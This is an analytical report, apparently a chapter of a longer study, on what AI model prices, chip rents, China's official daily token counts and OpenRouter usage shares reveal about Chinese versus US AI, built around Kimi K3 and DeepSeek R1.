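When Moonshot published the weights, most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter charged exactly what Moonshot did (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). By the autumn there was more competition. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* compares 17 services using a blended price, which assumes that 70% of tokens are input stored from earlier requests, 20% are new input and 10% are output. Moonshot's blended price was $2.31 per million tokens, and the cheapest host's was $1.72. Unless that host was losing money, serving K3 on its chips cost at most $1.72 per million tokens, or $1.20 if it paid Moonshot 30% of its price. Moonshot's price was therefore at least a third higher than the cost of serving K3 on that host's chips.

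The cost of running a model depends on the host's chips, which matters when comparing countries. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of serving R1 at $0.08–0.11 per million tokens on Nvidia's GB200 systems and $0.59–2.18 on the older H100s, depending on how quickly each user receives text. At matched speeds, serving R1 on H100s costs seven to 20 times as much. US hosts' prices can show that a Chinese model is cheap to run on the newest hardware, but a Chinese company that can't buy this hardware may have much higher costs.

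### The cost of completing a task

A price per token is also a poor guide to what customers end up paying, because models use very different numbers of tokens. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and customers pay for it. The cost of a task is

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price,

with a lower rate for stored input. Artificial Analysis adds this up over a fixed set of tests. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives the results from around K3's release:

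| Model | Developer's country | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the whole test suite | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

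K3's output price was half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the suite with K3 cost only 29% less. K3 generated about 130 million tokens, twice the median for other models, and at $15 per million those tokens account for about $2,000 of its $2,437 bill. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per task at $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol, a saving of only 10%. That average gives the individual tests different weights, so K3's discount depends on the mix of work.

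The cheapest model in the table is Grok 4.5, which is American. It cost about a quarter as much to test as the Chinese model K3, although it was somewhat weaker. A low price is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is Chinese.

Costs per task are comparable only within one version of a test suite. On a later version, K3 cost $1.81–2.37 per task even at its low-effort setting, depending on the host, according to Artificial Analysis. Cost per task also leaves out time, which is where K3 did worst. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took an average of 56 minutes per task on a set of long office tasks, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5. K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task, which accounts for nearly all of that time at Moonshot's speed of about 35 tokens a second.

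### What outsiders could infer from R1 and K3

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2025 | July 2026 |
| Input price per million tokens | $0.55 | $3.00 |
| Output price per million tokens | $2.19 | $15.00 |
| Output price of a leading US rival | $60 (OpenAI o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Discount to that rival | 96% | 50% |
| Parameters in total | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
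| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 104 billion |

R1's price was good evidence that DeepSeek could serve a strong reasoning model cheaply. OpenAI's output price was 27 times as high, but that ratio is not good evidence that DeepSeek was 27 times as efficient. OpenAI had almost no competition in reasoning models when it set its $60 price, so the price may have included a very large margin. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's serving cost, so they can't tell how much of the gap came from DeepSeek's efficiency and how much from OpenAI's profit.

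The price was also no evidence of what training cost. Outsiders took their estimate of that cost from a separate figure of about $5.6 million, which covered training the model underneath R1 but not the earlier research and experiments. A peer-reviewed account later put the computing cost of one of the last stages of R1's own training at about $294,000. But investors learned of the low price and the low training figure together, treated them as one piece of news about how many chips AI would need, and sold Nvidia's shares. After K3's release, the heaviest losses were at rival Chinese developers instead.

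That difference makes sense, because Moonshot priced K3 like a frontier model and expected customers to pay for quality. As Taboga argues, K3 brought no drop in costs comparable to R1's. K3 uses 2.8 times as many parameters per token as R1, which should make it more expensive to run on the same chips, but its output price is 6.8 times as high. Size alone probably doesn't explain the increase, especially since chips had improved in the meantime.

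More customers wanted Kimi K3 than Moonshot could serve. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reported that requests brought Moonshot's computing cluster close to its limit within 48 hours of the launch, and that the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to reopen them gradually as it added capacity. This rules out weak demand as an influence on K3's price. Prices also understated the shortage, because Moonshot was limiting access by turning customers away and not only through price.

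K3's slow output also suggests that Moonshot was short of chips. A provider can use a machine to serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. In SemiAnalysis's figures for R1 on H100s, serving about 95 users at once costs $0.59 per million tokens, and serving 16 at higher speed costs $2.18. A company short of chips would choose to serve more users at the slower speed. By the autumn, Moonshot's own service still produced only 38 tokens a second, while eight of the 12 other companies hosting K3 exceeded 100. One of them, Fireworks, charged the same blended price as Moonshot and was three times as fast, so the model itself was not the main cause of the slowness.

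None of this measures how many chips China has, because Moonshot is one start-up and a sudden success can overload a company even in a country with plenty of chips. Publishing the weights also let users run K3 on other companies' chips, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* observed, so Moonshot's shortage did not limit the model's spread for long.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

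The prices of R1 and K3 are hard to compare, partly because K3 is a much better model. Economists have the same problem with computers, whose prices can stay level for years while the machines get much better. One solution is to fix a level of capability and record the lowest price, at each date, of any model that reaches it.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026) that this price has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Their 2025 working paper found that a model of GPT-4's class became a thousand times cheaper in about two years, which means the price halved about every two and a half months. Passages from the journal article quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* give three causes: developers get the same quality from smaller models, chips and serving software have improved, and sellers compete harder.

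Yet buyers hardly pay less per token. On OpenRouter in 2025, the average price stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 for output. Customers used the savings to move up to better models, and the benchmark score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year. A flat average price therefore tells an analyst nothing about whether the technology is standing still. K3's $3 and $15 happen to be exactly what Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when R1 came out, and K3 scores about 25 points higher on Epoch AI's index. (K3 also writes far more tokens per task, so customers don't get all of that improvement for free.)

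The journal article also reports that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured quality. The working paper gives nearly the same figure, based on an equation fitted to the prices and benchmark scores of 152 models. With scores and several other features equal, the natural logarithm of the price is about 2.0 lower for an open model, which is a discount of about 87%. Other versions of the equation give discounts between 85% and 91%.

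The discount is measured between open and closed models, so it isn't a measure of Chinese efficiency, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Any developer's open model faces price competition from independent hosts, and much of the discount is probably margin that closed developers can charge and hosts can't. Some of it may also compensate buyers for drawbacks that benchmarks miss, such as the weaker brands, privacy worries and poorer customer support that Demirer and colleagues suggest. If makers of open models tune them harder for benchmarks, as Epoch AI suspects, then an open model is less capable than a closed model with the same score, and the true discount is smaller.

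K3 doesn't fit the 90% rule. Artificial Analysis rated it level with Claude Opus 4.8, and K3 cost 40% less than Opus per token and about half as much per task.

### Chinese price cuts and price rises

Chinese developers first became known for low prices during a price war in 2024. In May, DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Within about two weeks, ByteDance offered a model at 0.8 yuan, Alibaba cut the input price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free, which meant serving them at a loss. Serving costs do not fall by 97% in two weeks, so whatever DeepSeek's own costs were, its rivals were responding to its price rather than to a sudden gain in their own efficiency.

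By April 2026, Alibaba, Z.ai and Baidu were all raising prices for models and cloud services, according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026). Moonshot's output price then rose from $4 for K2.6 to $15 for K3. Three possible explanations are a shortage of chips, better models, and pressure to make money. These explanations predict different things, so the evidence can partly distinguish between them.

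Moonshot's input price rose by more than 200% between K2.6 and K3, from about $0.95 to $3, which is much more than the improvement in quality would predict. In the working paper's equations, each extra point on Artificial Analysis's index goes with a price about 4–5% higher, so K3's 13-point lead over K2.6 would correspond to an increase of roughly 65–95%. This is a rough test because the index has changed since the paper's data were collected, but the gap is large. K3 also has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2.6 and should cost much more to run, which helps explain the gap. Together, size and quality could plausibly account for most of the rise.

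A shortage of chips should lead to rationing. Moonshot was already short of capacity in the spring, well before K3. After it released K2.5, it quickly ran low on capacity for API customers, and some companies offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Alibaba and Baidu raised prices for cloud services as well as models, which a shortage also explains better than an improvement in models does.

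But a shortage can't explain why Moonshot wants a share of other companies' revenue, because Amazon uses none of Moonshot's capacity when it runs K3 on its own chips. Moonshot's earlier K2 licence required large users only to display the model's name. The new terms came as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and they look like an attempt to earn more from the model. Gordon makes a similar case about Alibaba and Z.ai, which were also keeping some of their newest models closed, at least at first. Z.ai and MiniMax were under pressure to earn more, since each lost several times its revenue in 2025.

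All three causes probably contributed, but we can't tell how much each one raised prices at Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai without knowing how heavily their chips were being used. K3's price mostly reflects the model itself, so Moonshot's rationing is better evidence of scarcity.

The price rises also didn't extend to every Chinese developer. Willison reported that DeepSeek's V4 Flash, in a version from the end of July 2026, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, or about $0.03 per task. It scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 44 for K2.6, which had come out in April at $4 per million output tokens. So the price of a fixed level of capability kept falling in China, by a factor of about 15 on output tokens in just over three months, even while the best-known Chinese model became much more expensive.

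### What it costs to rent a chip

An API price changes with the model, the software and the seller's strategy. The hourly rent of a particular chip is a better measure of scarcity because the chip, an H100 for example, is the same product every year.

Lee's *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?* puts the price of an H100 on a long contract in early 2025 at about $1.75–2.50 an hour, so DeepSeek's assumption of $2 for its similar chips was reasonable. Across that range, DeepSeek's daily cost would have been between about $76,000 and $109,000, and R1's full prices would still have been five to seven times the cost.

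Rent can be compared with the cost of owning the hardware. An H100-equivalent bought for about $25,000 and used continuously for four years costs $0.71 an hour, before buildings, electricity, staff and interest. Rents far above the full cost, including those items, suggest that buyers are competing for too few chips. Rents close to it suggest that supply has caught up, and rents below it would mean that owners had bought too many.

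How a chip's rent changes over time is more informative than its level. The rent for an ageing chip should fall as better ones arrive, and SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 system now serves R1 for at most a seventh of what it costs on an H100. If H100 rents hold steady or rise anyway, demand for computing power is growing faster than chipmakers and data centres can meet it.

Analysts need to compare prices from similar contracts. A chip rented by the hour at short notice costs a different amount from one reserved for three years, and a large customer may pay well below the advertised rate. Many of the biggest users own their chips or rent them under private contracts, so the open market may be a small and unusual part of total chip use.

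US chip rents also do not measure scarcity in China, because export controls separate the two markets and a chip that is plentiful in the US can be very scarce in China. The most useful comparison would be between rents for the same chip in both countries on the same kind of contract. After allowing for differences in electricity and building costs, the gap would show roughly how much the controls raise rents in China. It would not account for the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ease the shortage without appearing in the Chinese market.

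## Token counts reported by companies and governments

High chip rents show unmet demand for computing power, while token counts come closer to measuring how much AI people already use. In March 2026 Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, said the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, over 1,000 times as many as at the start of 2024 (Zhu 2026, *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*). Many Chinese reports use "token calls" to mean the number of tokens, not the number of requests.

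### What a token count adds up

A token total may cover input, output or both. It may or may not include reasoning tokens, which the user often doesn't see, and cached tokens, which are input the provider has stored from an earlier request.

Pictures, sound and video also become tokens. Making a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than writing an article, as an industry analyst pointed out in *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026), a news report on an official Chinese study of the internet. A company's total may also combine tokens that customers pay for with those used by free apps and by its own staff and products.

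Agents inflate the count most. Suppose that someone wants a plan for a three-day business trip to Guangzhou, an example that Zheng Weimin gave Global Times. A chatbot might read a 200-token request and write an 800-token plan from memory, which makes 1,000 tokens. An agent would look up flights and hotels first. Say that it calls the model 20 times, starting with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and that each call adds 1,000 tokens of search results and notes. The model doesn't remember earlier calls, so it has to read the whole record again each time. With n calls, S tokens at the start and a tokens added per call,

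input tokens = nS + a × n(n − 1)/2.

Here the model reads 40,000 + 190,000 = 230,000 tokens and might write another 5,000. The user gets a plan as long as the chatbot's and probably more reliable, but it takes 235 times as many tokens. The number of tokens read also grows much faster than the number of calls, so an agent that needed 40 calls would read 860,000.

About 209,000 of the 230,000 input tokens are text the model has already processed. If the provider cached all of that text and didn't count cached tokens, the trip would add about 26,000 tokens to its total instead of 235,000. Two companies could therefore honestly report figures that differ by a factor of about nine for the same work.

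That ratio falls within Zheng's range of 10 to 1,000 times, but other published estimates are lower. The Chinese bank CITIC estimated that an agent's task uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a chat, according to *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape*, a June 2026 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, gave an estimate of 10 to 50 times for coding agents.

The count also depends on the *tokenizer*, the part of a model's software that cuts text into tokens. CGTN reported that Chinese text takes 11–64% more tokens than English on Claude and GPT models, while Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek handle Chinese more efficiently. A Chinese office that switched from a US model to a Chinese one could therefore use fewer tokens for the same work.

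Wang Yuntao, an engineer at a state research institute, wrote in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *词元该如何定价* (2026) that the same sentence can produce several times as many tokens in one model as in another. Wang also cited a press investigation in which the same model solved the same school arithmetic problem on different platforms, and the number of tokens varied by up to ten times. He compared this to taking a taxi when nobody has tested the meter. Counts can differ between platforms because each adds its own hidden instructions and handles earlier conversation in its own way.

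### China's official series

Most of China's national figures come from the National Data Administration. In mid-2025, Liu put the daily total at more than 30 trillion tokens by the end of June, TechNode reported. In its later survey of data resources, the administration put the daily total at just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion at the end, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026).

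The two figures for June 2026 differ widely. CNFOL's *词元井喷更要重创新补短板* (2026), a commentary reposted from the state newspaper Economic Daily, gave nearly 175 trillion tokens and attributed the figure to the administration's monitoring. Two weeks later, state television reported more than 500 trillion.

| Period | Tokens a day in China | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
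| Start of 2025 | Just over 1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of June 2025 | Over 30 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | Nearly 175 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | Not stated |

Press reports of these figures don't list the companies covered or specify whether cached tokens are included. The companies may well count tokens differently, because China had not finished writing a standard definition. The Jamestown analysis reported in June that standards were still under discussion, and Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026) described work on metering and billing standards as ongoing in December.

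### Does the 2025 total fit the daily figures?

The administration's survey also reported a 2025 total of about 21.1 quadrillion (21,100 trillion) tokens, which works out to about 58 trillion a day.

The daily figures imply a much lower total for the year. If daily use rose in a straight line from 1 trillion to 30 trillion tokens in the first half of the year, and from 30 trillion to 100 trillion in the second, it averaged 15.5 trillion in the first half and 65 trillion in the second. That is about 40 trillion a day over the whole year, or 14.8 quadrillion in total, which leaves 6.3 quadrillion tokens unexplained.

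Assuming a different growth curve does little to reconcile the figures. Growth at a steady percentage rate would start more slowly and lower the average to about 34 trillion tokens a day. To reach 21.1 quadrillion after a first half like the one above, China's use would have had to triple overnight at the start of July and stay at 99 trillion tokens a day for the rest of the year.

The June figure may have been too low, since it came from an earlier announcement and the administration may have found more use in its full survey. But leaving June out and drawing a straight line from 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day still gives only 18.4 quadrillion for the year, so the annual total probably includes kinds of use that the daily figures don't. *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026), from the private company iiMedia Research, gives an even higher total for 2025 of 24.6 quadrillion, so the official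 total isn't obviously inflated.

Token volumes have still grown very fast, but the daily figures for 2025 could be wrong by about 40%, even before accounting for differences in what counts as a token.

### ByteDance and the rest of China

ByteDance's Doubao models were processing more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to CGTN. That is 86% of the national total of 140 trillion, and it would leave 20 trillion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and all other companies.

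ByteDance is very large, so a share of 86% isn't impossible, but the June figures imply an impossible 103%. TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026) reported that the president of ByteDance's cloud business put Doubao at 180 trillion tokens a day, which is more than the administration's national figure for the same month. Doubao's volume had grown more than tenfold in a year, so it was at most about 18 trillion a day in June 2025, or 60% of the national figure then.

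A company's token count can exceed its country's only if the two counts cover different things. ByteDance may count tokens that the administration leaves out, such as those used outside China, those used inside ByteDance's own products, or cached tokens. Dividing a company's figure by the national one therefore doesn't give its market share.

### Which June figure to believe

The administration's figure of 175 trillion tokens is consistent with its earlier figures. It is 25% above the March figure, which was itself 40% above the figure three months earlier. A figure of 500 trillion would mean that use more than tripled between March and June.

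The higher figure, more than 500 trillion tokens a day, is less well sourced. The state television report, which Wallstreetcn carried in *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, names neither the body that counted the tokens nor its method. People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) repeated the number in September and attributed it only to "data". In November state television was still giving more than 500 trillion as the latest figure, according to Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026). These two later reports add no evidence for the figure. The official study presented at Wuzhen in November, which used the administration's information, still gave 140 trillion for March.

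In mid-July, however, the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) said daily use had reached "several hundred trillion", which suggests a number higher than 175 trillion.

Hardware growth provides a rough check on the token counts. China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, according to industry ministry data in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Tokens per unit of capacity roughly doubled over the year if the lower June token figure is used, and rose sixfold if the higher one is used.

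The reported increase from 100 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in the first half of 2026 is harder to explain. Capacity at China's eight main computing hubs, which have close to 90% of the national total, grew by 54% in those six months, as 向 and 高 (2026) reported in *财经聚焦丨“词元”何以成数博会热词*. Each unit of capacity would therefore have had to process more than three times as many tokens. Better software can account for some of this, and Yicai reported that a system from Zheng's team serves 75% more requests on the same hardware, but a threefold gain is a lot to expect across a whole country in half a year. CCTV Finance's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) reported that electricity use by internet data services was up by only a little over 40% on the previous year, but those services do much besides AI.

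China has enough chips to process either 175 trillion or 500 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek reported processing 776 billion tokens in one day, which would take about 1,200 H100s running around the clock at the speeds LMSYS measured. At the same rate, 175 trillion tokens a day would need about 260,000 H100s, and 500 trillion would need about 750,000. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This comparison assumes that the average Chinese model needs about as much computing per token as DeepSeek's did, which is only a guess.

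The 500 trillion figure is probably a broader count, not the next point in the administration's series. A broader count could also include Doubao's 180 trillion, which the administration's figure is too small to include. Growth is better calculated from the official series ending at 175 trillion, because joining 140 trillion in March to 500 trillion in June shows a sharp acceleration that may mostly reflect a change in coverage.

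### Comparisons with US companies

The United States has no equivalent official series, so analysts compare China's with the counts that US companies announce. The counts cover very different things, and they can double in a few months, so their dates matter. The figures below are from 2025, when several companies and the Chinese government published counts at around the same time.

| Count | Date | As announced | Tokens a day |
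|---|---|---|---|
| China, official | End of June 2025 | Over 30 trillion a day | 30 trillion |
| Google, all products and services | July 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 32 trillion |
| Google, all products and services | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 trillion |
| Google, customers' direct API use | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 trillion |
| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 8.6 trillion |
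| Microsoft, Foundry service | Year to June 2025 | 500 trillion in the year | 1.4 trillion |

In mid-2025, Google alone was processing about as many tokens as China's official count for the entire country. The two counts differ in scope, because Google's is worldwide and includes its own products, but the comparison still shows that China's total was not unusually large at the time. In June 2026, the Economic Daily commentary called China the world's largest user of tokens. That may be true, but supporting it would require a US total that combines Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others without double counting. For example, Microsoft's Foundry sells OpenAI's models, so the same tokens could appear in both companies' figures.

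The most reasonable comparison in the table is between Google's and OpenAI's API figures. Both cover use by outside customers in the same month, and they are fairly similar in size. OpenAI's figure can't usefully be compared with China's total because it excludes ChatGPT, which already had more than 800 million weekly users.

ByteDance is best compared with Google as a whole, since both run huge consumer services as well as selling models. ByteDance's figure of 180 trillion tokens is from June 2026, eight months after Google's 43 trillion in October 2025, so comparing them directly would be badly misleading. If Doubao's count grew by the same percentage each month from 18 trillion in June 2025 to 120 trillion in March 2026, it was about 42 trillion in October 2025, almost level with Google's.

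A company's own growth rates are easier to use if it keeps its definition the same. Growth can still reflect a change of product more than a change in demand. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model drew 68 times as many tokens in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

### Economic value or activity?

Chinese officials argue that tokens measure more than activity. CnTechPost reported that Liu called token use a key indicator of the AI industry's ability to create value, and told journalists in March that its rise showed the industry had become much more competitive. TMTPost's *国家数据局：词元市场需求呈现爆发式增长* (2026) reports that in August Liu described tokens as a yardstick for metering, pricing, trading and settling AI services. People's Daily (2026) went further in May, writing that more tokens mean more valuable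 service.

Companies increasingly charge by the token, which gives business customers a reason not to waste tokens. Rising paid use is therefore evidence that customers get something worth at least the price. Rising use is much weaker evidence of this when the app is free, when a company uses the tokens itself, or when local governments pay for the use with vouchers.

Token counts are hard to interpret mainly because prices vary. A million output tokens cost 0.6 yuan (about $0.08) on ByteDance's Doubao Lite and $30 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to CGTN. Both add the same amount to a token count, although buyers of GPT-5.5 pay more than 350 times as much. Prices also fall quickly. The chairman of the Chinese company DataCanvas expected the cost of a token to drop to a thousandth of its 2026 level within three years, according to Xinhua. If that happened and customers' spending stayed the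 same, the token count would rise a thousandfold.

China's token counts are also far higher than what its users read and write themselves. The country had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June, according to a China Internet Network Information Center report cited in *Libro azul de Wuzhen*. The lower June figure works out to about 250,000 tokens per user per day, which is the length of a novel at one or two tokens per Chinese character. Most of the tokens must come from models reprocessing text, agents running in the background, video and other automated use.

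These tokens would also be worth little at retail prices. People's Daily reported that China Telecom sold 10 million tokens for 9.9 yuan a month. At that rate, China's 175 trillion tokens a day would cost about 63 billion yuan a year, or about 0.4% of the Chinese software industry's 2025 revenue of 15.48 trillion yuan. A service's benefit to the economy can far exceed its price, but token counts don't measure that benefit.

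Some people in the Chinese industry make the same objection. A vice-president of Ant Group and other speakers at a big-data conference in August said token volume was not the same as business value, 向 and 高 reported. Robin Li, Baidu's founder, proposed instead counting the agents that complete tasks each day, and Zheng thought this was more scientific, according to Global Times. Unlike a token count, this measure would not rise when an agent took 40 steps to do a task that needed only 20. But companies would have to agree on what an agent is and when it has finished a task, which seems harder than agreeing on how to count tokens.

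Wang suggested that token volumes could one day measure how far a region or industry has adopted AI, just as economists use electricity output and freight to track the economy. This seems a reasonable goal for measuring AI activity. But unlike a kilowatt-hour, which is the same amount of energy in every factory, a token doesn't represent a fixed amount of anything.

Token counts are therefore mainly evidence about diffusion, and they show how intensively people and machines use AI better than how many people use it. They provide only a minimum for computing capacity, like the 260,000 H100s above, because chips that are training models or sitting idle add nothing to the count. They provide almost no evidence about frontier capability, because a cheap model sorting customer complaints can add more tokens than the country's best model working on a hard proof.

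## Usage shares on routing platforms

OpenRouter, the leading routing platform, publishes how many tokens each model on it has processed. Unlike a national token count, these figures show which developers' models the platform's users choose. Many claims that Chinese models have overtaken American ones come from OpenRouter's rankings.

### How OpenRouter works

OpenRouter lets a developer use models from several companies through one account and one bill, instead of a separate account and bill for each company. The developer buys credit and names a model with each request, and OpenRouter passes the request to a company that runs that model. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the platform adds nothing to the providers' prices and instead charges a fee when customers buy credit. Demirer and colleagues put that fee at 5.5%. Customers who have an account with a provider can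 link it instead of buying credit, and pay OpenRouter 5% on use above $25,000 a month.

When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter chooses among them, and customers can tell it to prefer the cheapest or the fastest host. If one host fails, OpenRouter tries the next. This routing mostly affects which host is used rather than which model, so it has little direct effect on the shares of Chinese and US models. But a Chinese model's tokens may come from an American company's chips, so OpenRouter shares reflect where developers built the models and are not evidence about the chips in either country.

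OpenRouter ranks models by tokens processed over the past day, week or month, and separately charts each company's share of requests. OpenRouter warns that neither measures users or spending. A model can also climb the rankings without anyone paying for it. Developers sometimes offer a model free or at a discount, or test an unreleased one under another name, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4.1 as "Optimus Alpha". So a new model's first weeks in the rankings may partly reflect a promotion.

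OpenRouter also gives a 1% discount to customers who share data. Demirer and colleagues say it rewards customers for letting an app's calls count towards the rankings, while OpenRouter now says it rewards them for letting the company store prompts and answers. OpenRouter records the model and token count of every request whether or not customers share data, so the discount probably matters most for figures on what people use models for, which depend on customers who agreed to share.

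### The 100-trillion-token study

The most detailed account of this traffic is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It draws on records of billions of requests, containing over 100 trillion tokens, and concentrates on the 13 months to November 2025. The records include the time, model, token count and customer's billing region for each request, but not the text. The task labels come from a Google classifier, which OpenRouter ran on only the first 1,000 characters of the prompt in about 0.25% of requests.

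Chinese open-weight models (including any from Taiwan and Hong Kong) rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13.0% over the year, slightly below the 13.7% for open-weight models from everywhere else. Closed models from outside China averaged 70%.

On the platform, 83% of all tokens involved English prompts and only 5% involved simplified Chinese, so Chinese-speaking customers were probably not the main cause of the rise. More than half of the tokens that open-weight models processed were for role-play and storytelling rather than office work.

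Aubakirova and colleagues thought open-weight models had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30% of tokens, but the share did not stay there. Demirer and colleagues, who collected their own data from OpenRouter's website, found that the open-weight share had reached 45% in August 2025 and dropped to 25% by December, after many customers took up Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model from the US company xAI. By August 2026 it was 69%, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who tracks the rankings. Customers can easily switch models on OpenRouter, so one quarter's share is a poor predictor of the next quarter's.

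### The Chinese lead in 2026

None of the nine models that OpenRouter listed as most used in the first week of December 2025 were Chinese. Chinese models first passed US ones during a week in February 2026, but their unbroken lead began later. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a 30th straight week in the lead in late November, so the streak began in the week that ended on 3 May.

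The table gives weekly figures in trillions of tokens. The country totals cover only the ten most-used models, or nine in the week of 16–22 November.

| Week in 2026 | Whole platform | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66 |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 80 |
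| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.9 | 18.3 | 68 |
| 30 November–6 December | 235 | 135.4 | 21.3 | 78 |

The October figures are from Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, and the rest are from Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. A late-November Yicai headline put Chinese use at nine times that of foreign models (刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*). That ratio compares seven Chinese models with three American ones and leaves out 68 trillion tokens. If US models had processed all of those tokens, China would still have led that week by almost two to one, and the actual lead could have been much larger.

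Counting only the top ten models also understates the share of companies whose customers are spread across many models, which may include US laboratories with several tiers and versions. For the week beginning 20 July, Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 23% of all tokens. Chinese models could have had at most the other 77%, a ratio of 3.4 to one. If Sinolytics' figure of more than four to one was for a similar week, it probably covered only the leading models too.

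The ratio also swings a lot from week to week. It rose from about six to about nine in the last week of November, then fell back to about six the week after. One model, the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, accounted for about two-thirds of the leading Chinese models' gain in the first week, when its use rose from 65 trillion tokens to 100 trillion. The next week its use fell to 86 trillion, which accounted for just under half of the leading Chinese models' loss, while the leading US models' use grew by 16%. At its peak, the DeepSeek model processed about 40% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Without it, the late-November ratio would have been 3.6.

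American companies account for some of the Chinese lead. Wallstreetcn reported in July that US companies on OpenRouter were sending about 58% of their tokens to Chinese models, three times the share in mid-January. These companies first sent more tokens to Chinese models than to US ones in March.

### A smaller share of a much larger total

US laboratories lost share on OpenRouter even though use of their models there grew. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four US companies processed 0.34 trillion tokens in the week beginning 20 January 2025 and 13.19 trillion in the week beginning 20 July 2026, nearly 40 times as many. Their share fell from 64% to 23% because total use of the platform grew about 110-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens a week to 58 trillion.

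Almost all of the drop in share happened in the last six months of that period. In the year to January 2026, token use on the four companies' models grew about 14-fold, and their share fell only slightly, to 62%. Over the next six months, use of their models almost tripled, but use of all other models grew nearly 16-fold.

Some customers did switch. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But such switches were too few to reduce the US total, and most of the change in share came from new use going to other models.

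The trend in the autumn is less clear. Use of the US models in OpenRouter's top ten stayed at around 20 trillion tokens a week from September to early December, while the platform's total nearly doubled. US growth on the platform may have stalled, or it may have come from models outside the top ten. We can't use the top-ten figures to extend Taboga's series, because he counted all of the four companies' closed models, not just those in the top ten.

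### Tokens, requests and money

In the week to 6 December, the leading Chinese models processed more than six times as many tokens as the leading US models. But four US developers received 46.9% of text requests that week and four Chinese developers 43.9% (刘, 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*).

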